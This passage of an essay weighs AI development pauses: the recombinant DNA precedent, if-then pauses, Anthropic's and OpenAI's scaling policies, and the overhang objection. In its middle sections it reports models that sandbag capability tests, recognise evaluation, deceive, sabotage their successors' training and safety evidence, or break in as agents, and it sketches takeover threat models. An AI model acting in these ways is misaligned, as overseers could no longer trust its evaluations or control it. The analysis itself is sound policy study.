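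We can roughly illustrate this indirect benefit with the invented numbers from the earlier example, in which a six-month halt cut a 50% risk to 47.4%, a direct gain of 2.6 percentage points. Suppose the short halt also raises the chance of a later five-year halt by 15 percentage points, because governments now have a register and some practice. If research still removes 10% of the risk each year, the longer halt would cut the risk from 47.4% to 28.0%, or by 19.4 points. The higher chance of that halt would then reduce the expected risk by 0.15 × 19.4, or about 2.9 points, slightly more than the direct gain.

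The 15 points could be wrong even in sign, because politicians might be less willing to try again if the first pause achieved nothing. The calculation also ignores the objection that developers would make up the lost ground in one jump as soon as the pause ended. But the reply doesn't need the one-try premise, because being able to slow or stop development is useful against dangers of every size. Soares presumably saw some value in a first step, since he signed the letter.

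### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

When asked whether there was a precedent for such a pause, the Future of Life Institute cited the case of recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put it into bacteria, which then copied it. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread a dangerous gene.

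In July 1974, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group, later stressed in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that they had never asked for a general halt and thought a wide variety of experiments could go ahead.

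The request asked scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, rather than for a fixed period. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists objected but everyone complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and 16 journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, after a moratorium of seven months.

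The scientists at Asilomar lifted the moratorium because they had a scheme for containing the risk. Nobody had proved the experiments safe, there was very little data, and some of those present thought resuming was a blunder. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels, from the lowest, where researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench, to the highest, where they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. The precautions would be strict at first and change as people learned more. Some experiments stayed off limits, including those with genes for toxins or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

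The most useful idea to come out of the meeting was to use bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. For one class of experiment, the official guidelines that the National Institutes of Health issued in July 1976 required strains so weak that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also explains why scientists followed the guidelines even though they were never law. The National Institutes of Health funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money, and biologists were already used to its committees.

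It helped a lot that the field consisted of many small experiments. A biologist could start with a harmless gene and a weakened strain, check whether anything survived outside the dish, and use the result to decide how careful to be next time. Each experiment was a partial try, similar enough to the next for its lessons to carry over. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that most such experiments were by then unregulated and that some were part of the curriculum in good high schools. Berg put the total at hundreds of millions by 2004, with no documented hazard to public health.

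The biologists feared new plagues and irreversible damage to the environment, yet they resumed most of their work before they knew how large the risks were. That would have been reckless if they had expected the first escape to kill everyone. The precedent therefore suggests that people can justify a pause without the one-try premise.

The recombinant DNA case has several weaknesses as an analogy for AI. Frontier training runs are few and enormous, and AI developers have no good equivalent of the weakened bacteria used in gene research. A weakened strain still copies the gene a biologist wants to study, but an AI model too weak to be dangerous may not show the behaviour a safety researcher needs to see.

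The two cases also differ commercially. Recombinant DNA had no practical application in 1975, while AI companies in 2023 had products to sell and rivals to beat. Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle later disputes, such as those over stem cells and modified crops, partly because of economic self-interest. That reason applies at least as well to AI, though he wasn't discussing it.

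Asilomar is also an odd example for people who object to unelected technology leaders. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes its "near-mythic" reputation as a model of scientists governing themselves, and critics in the 1970s complained that biologists were making policy on matters that concerned the public. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted independent experts and governments involved, a process more democratic than Asilomar and probably slower.

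The postponed experiments turned out to be harmless. The moratorium shows that scientists can organise a pause and end it sensibly, but nobody knows how well the same arrangements would have worked if one of the experiments had been deadly.

### After the letter

No pause followed. On 30 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there was no sign of even a slowdown and that competition had intensified. When the six months ended in September, it published a review with statements from prominent signers. By then, the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety.

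The signers disagreed about how much the letter had achieved. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the Future of Life Institute that he had supported it to make experts' fears widely known and see how people responded, and he found the results "mindblowing". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw a lot of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, and no major company had promised to be open about the data it used to train its models.

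Marcus's complaint is some evidence that six months may be too short. Even with the public alarmed and politicians paying attention, governments spent the period on hearings and drafts. They might have moved faster if the companies had stopped and everyone had known when training would resume. But legislators who want binding rules in place before the next generation of models should probably plan for a longer pause, or one that lasts until those rules are in place.

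## If-then pauses

The 2023 letter called on companies to stop immediately, regardless of what the next model could do. An if-then pause begins only when there is evidence that a particular model is dangerous or close to it. Someone therefore has to build such a model before the pause begins, and the policy works only if people survive that.

### From a capability to a stop

An if-then commitment needs a named capability, a test for it, a list of the safeguards it requires, and a promise to stop if they are missing. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggests that a novice weapon-maker might have $50,000 and six months, and that a model would count as dangerous if it gave the novice, say, a better than 10% chance of success. Without figures like these, a company could always argue that its model wasn't yet capable enough to count as dangerous.

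Testing for the capability is harder than naming it. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model, give another group only textbooks and a search engine, and tell both to make the weapon. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers need substitutes. Volunteers can attempt equally difficult laboratory work on a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, and the transcripts show which questions a dangerous model would have to answer. Most testers in 2024 instead quizzed the model on chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper. A model that fails an easy quiz is clearly not a weapons expert, but one that passes could offer anything from textbook information to competent help with making a weapon.

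Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed pairing each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so he thinks the developer should arguably assume it is dangerous.

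A red team, perhaps from outside the company, then tests the safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving dangerous help. The safeguards pass only if the team fails. Judging whether the model's weights are safe from theft is harder, because a single weakness can defeat many other protections.

The length of the pause is the time needed to build the safeguards minus the warning time. If the safeguards take eighteen months to build and the warning comes a year before the dangerous model, the pause lasts six months, while eighteen months' warning means there is no pause.

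### Six tripwires

Karnofsky's sketch lists six capabilities that might deserve a commitment of this kind:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately funded state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of the same sort;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each vote or mind it changes;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately funded state;
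- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws;
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

To qualify, a capability had to bring a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Humanity has recovered from much worse. A paper quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer estimates that Covid would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, more than 100 times the higher threshold.

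The danger also had to remain large after people had started to respond to it. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a danger that might not meet this condition. After the first wave of AI fraud, banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, and might contain the damage before it grew too large. If-then commitments are for dangers where waiting to learn from the first failure would be too harmful, which is a much weaker condition than the one-try premise.

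### The case for waiting until a model is dangerous

Companies often call a set of if-then commitments a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy argued that people who want a pause presumably have some idea of what should end it, and might as well write that condition into a policy and campaign for companies and governments to adopt it. The researcher added that people who want a permanent stop can do the same with a condition that is essentially impossible to meet.

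He also thought such a policy would be easier to accept, because companies would be giving up possible future profits instead of present ones. People who think dangerous AI is decades away can agree to it because they expect it to require little more than some tests, as can people who think it is a year away and expect a pause within the year.

Other supporters of conditional pauses also argued in 2023 that a later pause could well last longer, since clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. A later pause would also give safety researchers stronger models to study. They conceded that an immediate pause is simpler to explain, harder to cheat on, and less likely to come too late. To reduce the risk of pausing too late, one of them suggested a very cautious trigger, such as a model completing ten of the tasks that testers then used to see whether an AI could copy itself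 and survive without human help.

Karnofsky would have preferred something stricter. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. It would then proceed in small steps and pause again whenever the next step carried more than a negligible risk of catastrophe, which he thought might plausibly go on for decades. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at 10% to 90% if people built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He backed if-then pauses as a compromise with people who worry less. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Some readers thought this might explain why he settled for so little.

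### Some tries have to be safe

The case for an if-then pause barely changes without the one-try premise. On the strong many-tries view, a pandemic or a wave of attacks on hospitals is still worth preventing, and asking a developer to wait for its safeguards is a modest demand. The case is strongest on the weak view, because people use each model to learn how to test and protect the next, and they stop when their safeguards fall behind.

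If-then pauses are a problem for somebody who accepts the premise and thinks the next model might be the critical try. By the time testers have a result, the model exists and is running on the company's computers. If it could take over from there, the test is itself part of the critical try, and a promise to stop afterwards comes too late to help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a milder version of this danger, which it calls high-stakes sabotage. AI companies already rely on their own models for much of their work. A model with enough access could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. Anthropic worries that this could "irreversibly" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A developer that kept such a model off the market but still used it internally would not remove the danger.

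A developer can try to avoid building the dangerous model by acting on a forecast. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, required tighter security for models that had reached a "high" level of risk or that OpenAI predicted would reach it. But a forecast based on weaker models is reliable only if the stronger model resembles them. So the developer has to assume either that building the dangerous model is survivable or that lessons from weaker models apply well to stronger ones.

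An if-then pause therefore depends on the opposite premise, that humanity gets some safe tries before the dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls for a halt because he doubts this premise. The primer more or less admits the difficulty. It says that completely ruling out a dangerous capability in a model will probably never be possible, and Karnofsky doubts the framework can be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

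*RSPs are pauses done right* separates capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from safety tests, which measure whether it would try. It argued in 2023 that careful engineers could make capability tests reliable, partly by training the model further on the task, but that nobody yet knew how to make reliable safety tests. For a partial try, a capability test may be enough, because a model that can't take over poses no takeover risk even if it would try. In a critical try the model can take over, so only a safety test is useful. The essay proposed leaving an explicit gap in the policies where that test should be and requiring developers to stop there until researchers understood models well enough to fill it.

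### How much a missed warning costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how heavily an if-then pause depends on its test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 5% chance with them, and its developer stops to add them only if the test detects the danger. If the test detects it with probability *d*, the remaining risk is

*d* × 5% + (1 − *d*) × 50%.

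A test that catches the danger 90% of the time leaves a risk of 9.5%, compared with 27.5% for a test that catches it half the time. Even with the better test, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the one case in ten that it misses.

Better safeguards do little if the test is poor. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, perfect safeguards reduce the risk only from 27.5% to 25%, because developers never apply them to the other half. Raising detection to 90% instead reduces the risk to 9.5%. From there, either a perfect test or perfect safeguards would have the same effect, reducing the risk to 5%.

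Running more tests helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent tests that each catch half of the dangerous models will together catch three quarters of them, which reduces the risk to about 16%. Two chemistry quizzes will probably miss the same things, though, so the second may add very little.

The calculation so far assumes that nothing can go wrong before the result arrives. If there is a 20% chance that the critical try comes before the trigger, when the safeguards aren't in place, even the 90% test leaves a risk of 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 9.5%, or 17.6%.

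A model might also recognise a dangerous-capability test and fail it on purpose. Researchers have evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested. If a third of dangerous models hid their abilities perfectly, a test that caught 90% of the rest would catch only 60% of all dangerous models and leave a risk of 23%.

### Early triggers and safety margins

Developers can make a test catch more dangerous models by setting the trigger below the level where danger begins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 100 points, and test scores scatter around true ability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trigger at exactly 100 misses half of the models that have just become dangerous. A lower trigger misses fewer of them but also stops more harmless models, such as one with a true ability of 80.

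| Trigger | Chance of catching a model at 100 | Risk that remains | Chance of stopping a harmless model at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| 87 | 90.3% | 9.4% | 24.2% |
| 77 | 98.9% | 5.5% | 61.8% |

Lowering the trigger from 87 to 77 removes about 3.9 percentage points of risk, but developers then stop harmless models more than twice as often. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the lower trigger saves about 39,000 lives on average, and a person might reasonably wonder whether so many false alarms are justified. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the lower trigger saves about 310 million lives on average. People can therefore justify having a trigger without the one-try premise, but the premise is a strong reason to set the trigger low.

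A lower trigger does little to catch models that hide. In the earlier example, catching 99% of the honest models instead of 90% reduces the risk only from 23% to about 20%, because the third that hide still get through.

The margin also has to allow for growth between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If a model is just outside the buffer and is next tested after a fourfold increase, it is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If testers waited for an eightfold increase, the model could pass the threshold before they tested it again.

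Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such things confidently. It asked instead for evidence that a model was sufficiently far from the danger level, along with informal estimates of how further growth would affect the model. It also began testing every six months instead of every three, unless effective compute grew fourfold first, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Not knowing how large a margin should be is a fair objection to the number six, but it makes a generous margin more important, since the table's trigger at 87 is safe enough only if the scores scatter by about 10 points.

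A low trigger could start the construction of safeguards without immediately stopping all work, and a higher one could stop development if the safeguards were late. The same 2024 revision moved a little in this direction by turning one threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but wouldn't automatically change the safeguards.

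### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

GovAI points out that Anthropic's original promise to pause always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

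The clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on stronger protections, chiefly against people who want to make chemical and biological weapons. The protections include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy drove it to build these safeguards and that they proved affordable. So the "if" and the "then" both worked, but because the safeguards were ready, this is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have stopped without them.

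Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are still strict. At the highest threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't do much more catastrophic harm with its model. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

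- It has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

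"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. In version 3.0, it meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Oddly, the first promise lets a rival end the pause by catching up, even if Anthropic's model is no safer than before. In the economic model mentioned earlier, a follower overtakes a paused leader after about twelve months, so such a pause might last a year at most. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race against companies with doubtful safeguards.

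Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed several times since. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, calling this a clarification. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue rather than accelerate. That concern is sensible, but a critic could reply that steady progress can also carry a model past a dangerous level.

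### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It adds that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Some more invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose two companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 36%, and it falls to 20% if one stops. The stop would backfire only if it raised the other company's risk from 20% to above 36%, which seems like a large increase for one rival's absence to cause. But suppose there are eleven companies with an independent 5% risk each, for a total of about 43%. If one stops, the total falls only to about 40%, and the stop backfires if the risk from each of the others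 rises above about 5.5%. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger in a crowded race. It applies equally whether or not a catastrophe would be final, so people who accept the one-try premise can't simply dismiss it.

The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic reports that once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act, and the political climate had meanwhile turned against regulation. One company alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for stronger models, since the think tank RAND considers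 the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

A similar problem arose with models that automate AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the first threshold for this ability, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

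A company that has to stop when it reports a danger has a reason not to report it. GovAI describes this as another justification for the rewrite, which Karnofsky led. If an honest answer means pausing while rivals continue, staff will be under pressure to decide that a model falls just short of the danger threshold. In the earlier calculation, a promise to stop could lower *d*, the chance of detecting the danger, by enough to do more harm than good. But this seems a better argument for having outsiders run the test than for dropping the promise. Version 3.0 requires regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them, though Anthropic still writes the reports and chooses the reviewers.

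GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. Mowshowitz agreed that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. Both points are fair to Anthropic, but they give little reason to rely on voluntary if-then pauses. A reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* had made a similar complaint at the start of 2025. He thought the title could be roughly right about policies that governments enforce, perhaps internationally, but wrong about voluntary ones.

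### The threshold for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI followed the if-then pattern more closely in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

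On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to cross the critical threshold. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began giving other customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI paused when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, so this trigger had a safety margin. The pause also covered work inside the company, where a model can do harm before any customer sees it. But OpenAI was dealing with a real break-in by its own agents at the time, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for its caution.

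The release doesn't show that OpenAI broke an if-then promise, because a framework can allow a company to release a dangerous model if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Whether a release is acceptable under such a rule depends on how well the safeguards work. If some users get past the refusals and attack a bank, people can probably repair the damage and improve the safeguards. If safeguards failed on a model that could disempower humanity, people would have no such opportunity, so its developer would need far better evidence before releasing it on similar terms.

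### Triggers that may already have gone off

One critic of AI companies argues that they should act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. In 2020, a cautious person might have promised to stop if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Systems have since done that, or something close to it, and nobody stopped. Researchers don't agree on what safeguards this behavior requires, so the critic wants companies to pause at least until researchers agree and the safeguards are in place. He thinks companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it truly met the 2020 condition.

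This argument is a useful check on the temptation to keep loosening a trigger. A trigger seems reasonable while it is far off, but as models approach it, people find reasons to think it was too strict. Even if each revision is sensible by itself, the pause might never happen.

Still, people do learn that some triggers were badly chosen. Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves, explaining that it no longer thought the capability, at the level first considered, needed the stronger safeguards. That could be an honest lesson from partial tries. It is also hard to know which triggers a cautious person would have listed in 2020, and anyone who makes that list now can choose conditions that models have already met. It would be fairer to collect the triggers that companies and researchers actually published, and ask for a public explanation whenever someone relaxes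 one.

The danger of relaxing a trigger too far depends on whether humanity gets only one try. If failures are recoverable, people can tighten the trigger again after an accident. But if the next failure might be final, people may not get the chance to correct the mistake, so the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to relax the trigger.

Another objection concerns how the pause ends. Under the usual wording, a developer stops "until" its safeguards are ready, which suggests that they soon will be. A supporter of the 2023 letter replied that people may at some point not know how to make the next system safe, and that doing so might not even be possible. He added that a company deciding for itself when to resume faces the same competition that made it reluctant to stop. He would rather have developers satisfy an outside body that continuing is safe, with no presumption that they eventually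 will.

That seems right for any trigger near the critical try. A company can estimate how long it will take to build software that screens questions about weapons, because that is an engineering project, but nobody can say when there will be a reliable test of whether a model would try to take over. An if-then pause that had to wait for such a test could last for decades, and would then differ from Yudkowsky's halt mainly in starting later.

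## The objection that a pause stops the learning, and the replies

During a halt to training, nobody builds the next model, so nobody finds out how it would fail. This makes the weak many-tries view an argument against pausing. If partial tries teach people enough to pass the critical one, a pause keeps people from learning what those tries would have taught them.

The best-known version of this argument comes from a debate the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. Scott Alexander wrote in his summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

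### Learning from feedback

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, who led research on the inner workings of models at the research group EleutherAI, argues that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers need a feedback loop. They measure how the system behaves, choose a correction and apply it. In her view, a pause in 2023 would have broken that loop by confining safety researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which developers could already align fairly well.

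In her view, the field had already gone through one such pause. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and she thinks much of what they produced was misleading. Once researchers had capable language models, they learned to turn these models into helpful assistants by training them on people's judgements of the models' answers.

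Belrose doesn't reject the one-try premise outright, but she thinks the main reason to fear it is a fast takeoff, in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable than the people and systems supervising it. If each model is only modestly stronger than the last, people can correct its faults and use well-tested models to check new ones. So whether humanity gets only one try depends partly on policy, and a pause that ended in a sudden jump could create the one-try situation its supporters fear.

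Some of her argument is now out of date. If a pause began in late 2026 and left existing models in use, researchers could study far stronger systems than GPT-4, including some that can tell when they are being tested, and wouldn't have to go back to toy experiments. But the next model may always fail in a way that present ones don't. One reader of her essay pointed out that no safety theory had predicted hallucinations, the falsehoods that chatbots confidently make up.

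Other readers replied that researchers already had more to study than they could manage. One thought GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Another noted that researchers trying to understand models' inner workings were still struggling with ones the size of GPT-2, then two generations old. Belrose conceded that she didn't literally expect a return to pure theory, only research of "considerably lower quality".

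That objection is much weaker. A pause also stops work on capabilities, so safety research wouldn't fall further behind while it lasted. Even if each month of research taught people only half as much as usual, they would still know more at the end of the pause than at the start. To argue that pausing does harm, Belrose needs to show that it also leaves people worse off later, for example by giving them less time with the stronger models they will eventually build.

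Belrose is also optimistic about alignment in general. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, and she thinks training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't help the model perform well. A critic replied that developers can see a billion unlabelled numbers without understanding them. Belrose said her optimism makes a pause less attractive, because the pause would bring less benefit and its side effects would matter more. Another reader answered that if alignment is easy, a pause that disrupts alignment research also does less harm.

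The objection from lost learning can't persuade someone who thinks lessons from weak models barely apply to superintelligence, because on that view a pause loses very little. It should worry people who expect the lessons to transfer, especially if they also support a halt of several decades.

### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's other main objection is that a pause could leave people with less time later. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies will be able to train models far stronger than any that exist when it ends. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. People would then have to go straight from a familiar model to a very unfamiliar one, without the partial tries that would have come in between.

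Belrose assumes that the computing power a given budget buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years. Better algorithms could matter much more. The table combines Belrose's rate for chips with the rate for algorithms in MIRI's draft treaty, where the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year.

| Length of pause | Growth in what a budget can achieve, from better chips alone | The same, from chips and algorithms together |
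|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| Three years | 2.3 times | 62 times |
| Ten years | 16 times | About 945,000 times |

The figures in the last column are surely too high for a long pause, since they assume that algorithms improve at full speed while nobody can test them on large models. But they suggest that a six-month pause creates only a small overhang, and that a long halt needs to restrict research on algorithms even more than research on chips. Most 2023 proposals covered neither kind of research, and Belrose thinks governments would find chip research particularly hard to stop because the same chips are used for games and science.

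People disagree widely even about the growth from chips. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* supposed that a new generation of chips would arrive every year, each four times as good as the last, so the same budget would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years. At Belrose's rate, it would buy 2.3 times as much.

The essay itself argues that a sharp jump is unlikely. Progress in AI needs several things at once, including chips and new people entering the field, and a pause would slow more than one of them. On this account, a jump would be likely only if a pause held back a single input while the others continued as before. This is a good reply for a broad pause but a weak one for a pause as narrow as the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

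Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found no good examples. The discussion of his findings mentions land speed records as a partial case, but the rapid progress didn't last, and few people put much effort into the technology. One reader on AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies are limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. If so, the lack of precedents is only mild evidence that AI would behave the same way.

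Companies also have to learn by doing. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a very large training run would go better if the developer had completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause that deprives safety researchers of practice would also deprive companies of it, so they may be unable to use all their new computing power at once.

There may also be no need for everyone to resume at once. One of Belrose's readers imagined that, without a limit on training runs, dangerous AI would arrive in 2030 with a run of 10³⁰ operations. A limit of 10²³, far below what GPT-4 took, would be easy to evade and would leave researchers with weak models. A limit of 10²⁸ would let them study very strong ones. At the rate of algorithmic progress in the table, dangerous AI would then arrive a little over four years later, with the limit still in place. The same reader also suggested a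 limit that started at about 10²⁶ in 2023 and doubled every year.

An overhang could make a pause counterproductive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a month of research on the last models before the critical try is worth three months of research now. A six-month pause today then adds the equivalent of two months of that late research, so it does harm if the overhang shortens the final period by more than two months. A short pause with a gradual restart would probably do no net harm, but a ten-year pause that ended overnight could easily shorten the final period too much.

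Bostrom's 2026 working paper repeats the overhang objection in a long list of ways a pause could backfire. One reader replied that if chips and algorithms keep improving, the pause has already failed, because a successful pause would stop both. This reply is fair to people who want a total halt, but they then have to defend a much more intrusive policy than a limit on training.

### Temporary pauses that become permanent

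Matthew Barnett worried in the same debate that a pause might not end at all. He divided past moratoria into two groups. In the first, people lifted the restrictions fairly quickly:

- the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA;
- the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research;
- a partial moratorium on genetic screening that the US Food and Drug Administration imposed in 2013.

In the second, governments turned the moratorium into a lasting ban:

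- the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963;
- moratoria in various countries on cloning humans and on making genetic changes that their descendants would inherit.

He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through laws with no fixed end date. Governments might do this deliberately or by extending a pause they had intended to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Regulation can also become so strict that it amounts to a ban. Alexander's example is California, which has in effect stopped people from building houses without needing a police state.

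AI seems especially likely to end up in the second group if governments require proof of safety. Barnett doubted that anyone could provide such proof within decades, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Fear of an overhang could also lead a government to keep extending the pause. But opponents can't count the full harm of both a permanent pause and the jump, because the jump would happen only if the pause ended.

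Bostrom suggests that a pause could also drag on because people might always prefer to wait a little longer when the date for launching superintelligence arrives, just as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off. Even if each generation is perfectly consistent, the people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, with good personal reasons to leave the risk to their successors.

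Barnett's deeper worry is about enforcement. In 2023 he thought that training human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around a million dollars and would soon cost much less. A decades-long ban would have to keep almost everyone from doing this, and he suspected that only a worldwide police state could do that. Belrose added that permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

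Opponents of a pause also make a one-try argument, about a government that nobody could remove, and it needs the same scrutiny as the argument about AI. Barnett argues that such a regime could do lasting damage, citing East Germany, where voters still differ from those in the west. But East Germany's government fell, so the example is better evidence that people can recover from tyranny than that they can't. Alexander thinks treaties are much more likely to fail because they are too weak than because they are too strong, since people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops.

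Barnett's warning that a pause might last indefinitely matters if campaigners want six months and could get thirty years, but it isn't an objection to a campaign for an indefinite halt. One reader of Belrose's essay said that any serious pause would last until there was worldwide agreement on a way to make AI safe, and asked when a moratorium had ever had a fixed expiry date. Critics of that proposal have to argue that the halt itself would do more harm than good.

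People who want a short pause can reduce the danger of it becoming permanent by writing down what would end it. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the gain-of-function pause both had such a condition, and both ended. Barnett's examples of lasting bans seem different, because many people thought the activity was wrong in itself or expected to gain little from it. Politicians might not honour a clear condition, but they would find it harder to extend the pause without admitting that they had changed its purpose.

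### Time to learn between tries

Someone who expects many tries also has a reason to want pauses between them. To learn from a failure, people have to notice it, find the cause, fix it and check that the fix works, and then other developers have to adopt the fix. If the next, stronger model arrives before then, developers may repeat the mistake with a more dangerous system.

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and investigating and repairing a serious fault takes nine months. If the first model has the fault, the second and third will come out before the repair is ready, and the fourth will be the first to benefit. If the third model is the critical try, the repair will come too late. Had the company waited nine months between models, it could have repaired the fault before releasing the second. The same effect appeared in the earlier calculation, in which haste halved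 what people learned from each try.

This argument for pausing assumes that humanity gets more than one try. If a fault lets criminals break into hospitals, making the same mistake three times is worse than making it once, even if every hospital recovers. Someone who holds the weak many-tries view can therefore reject a thirty-year halt and still want a few months between frontier models.

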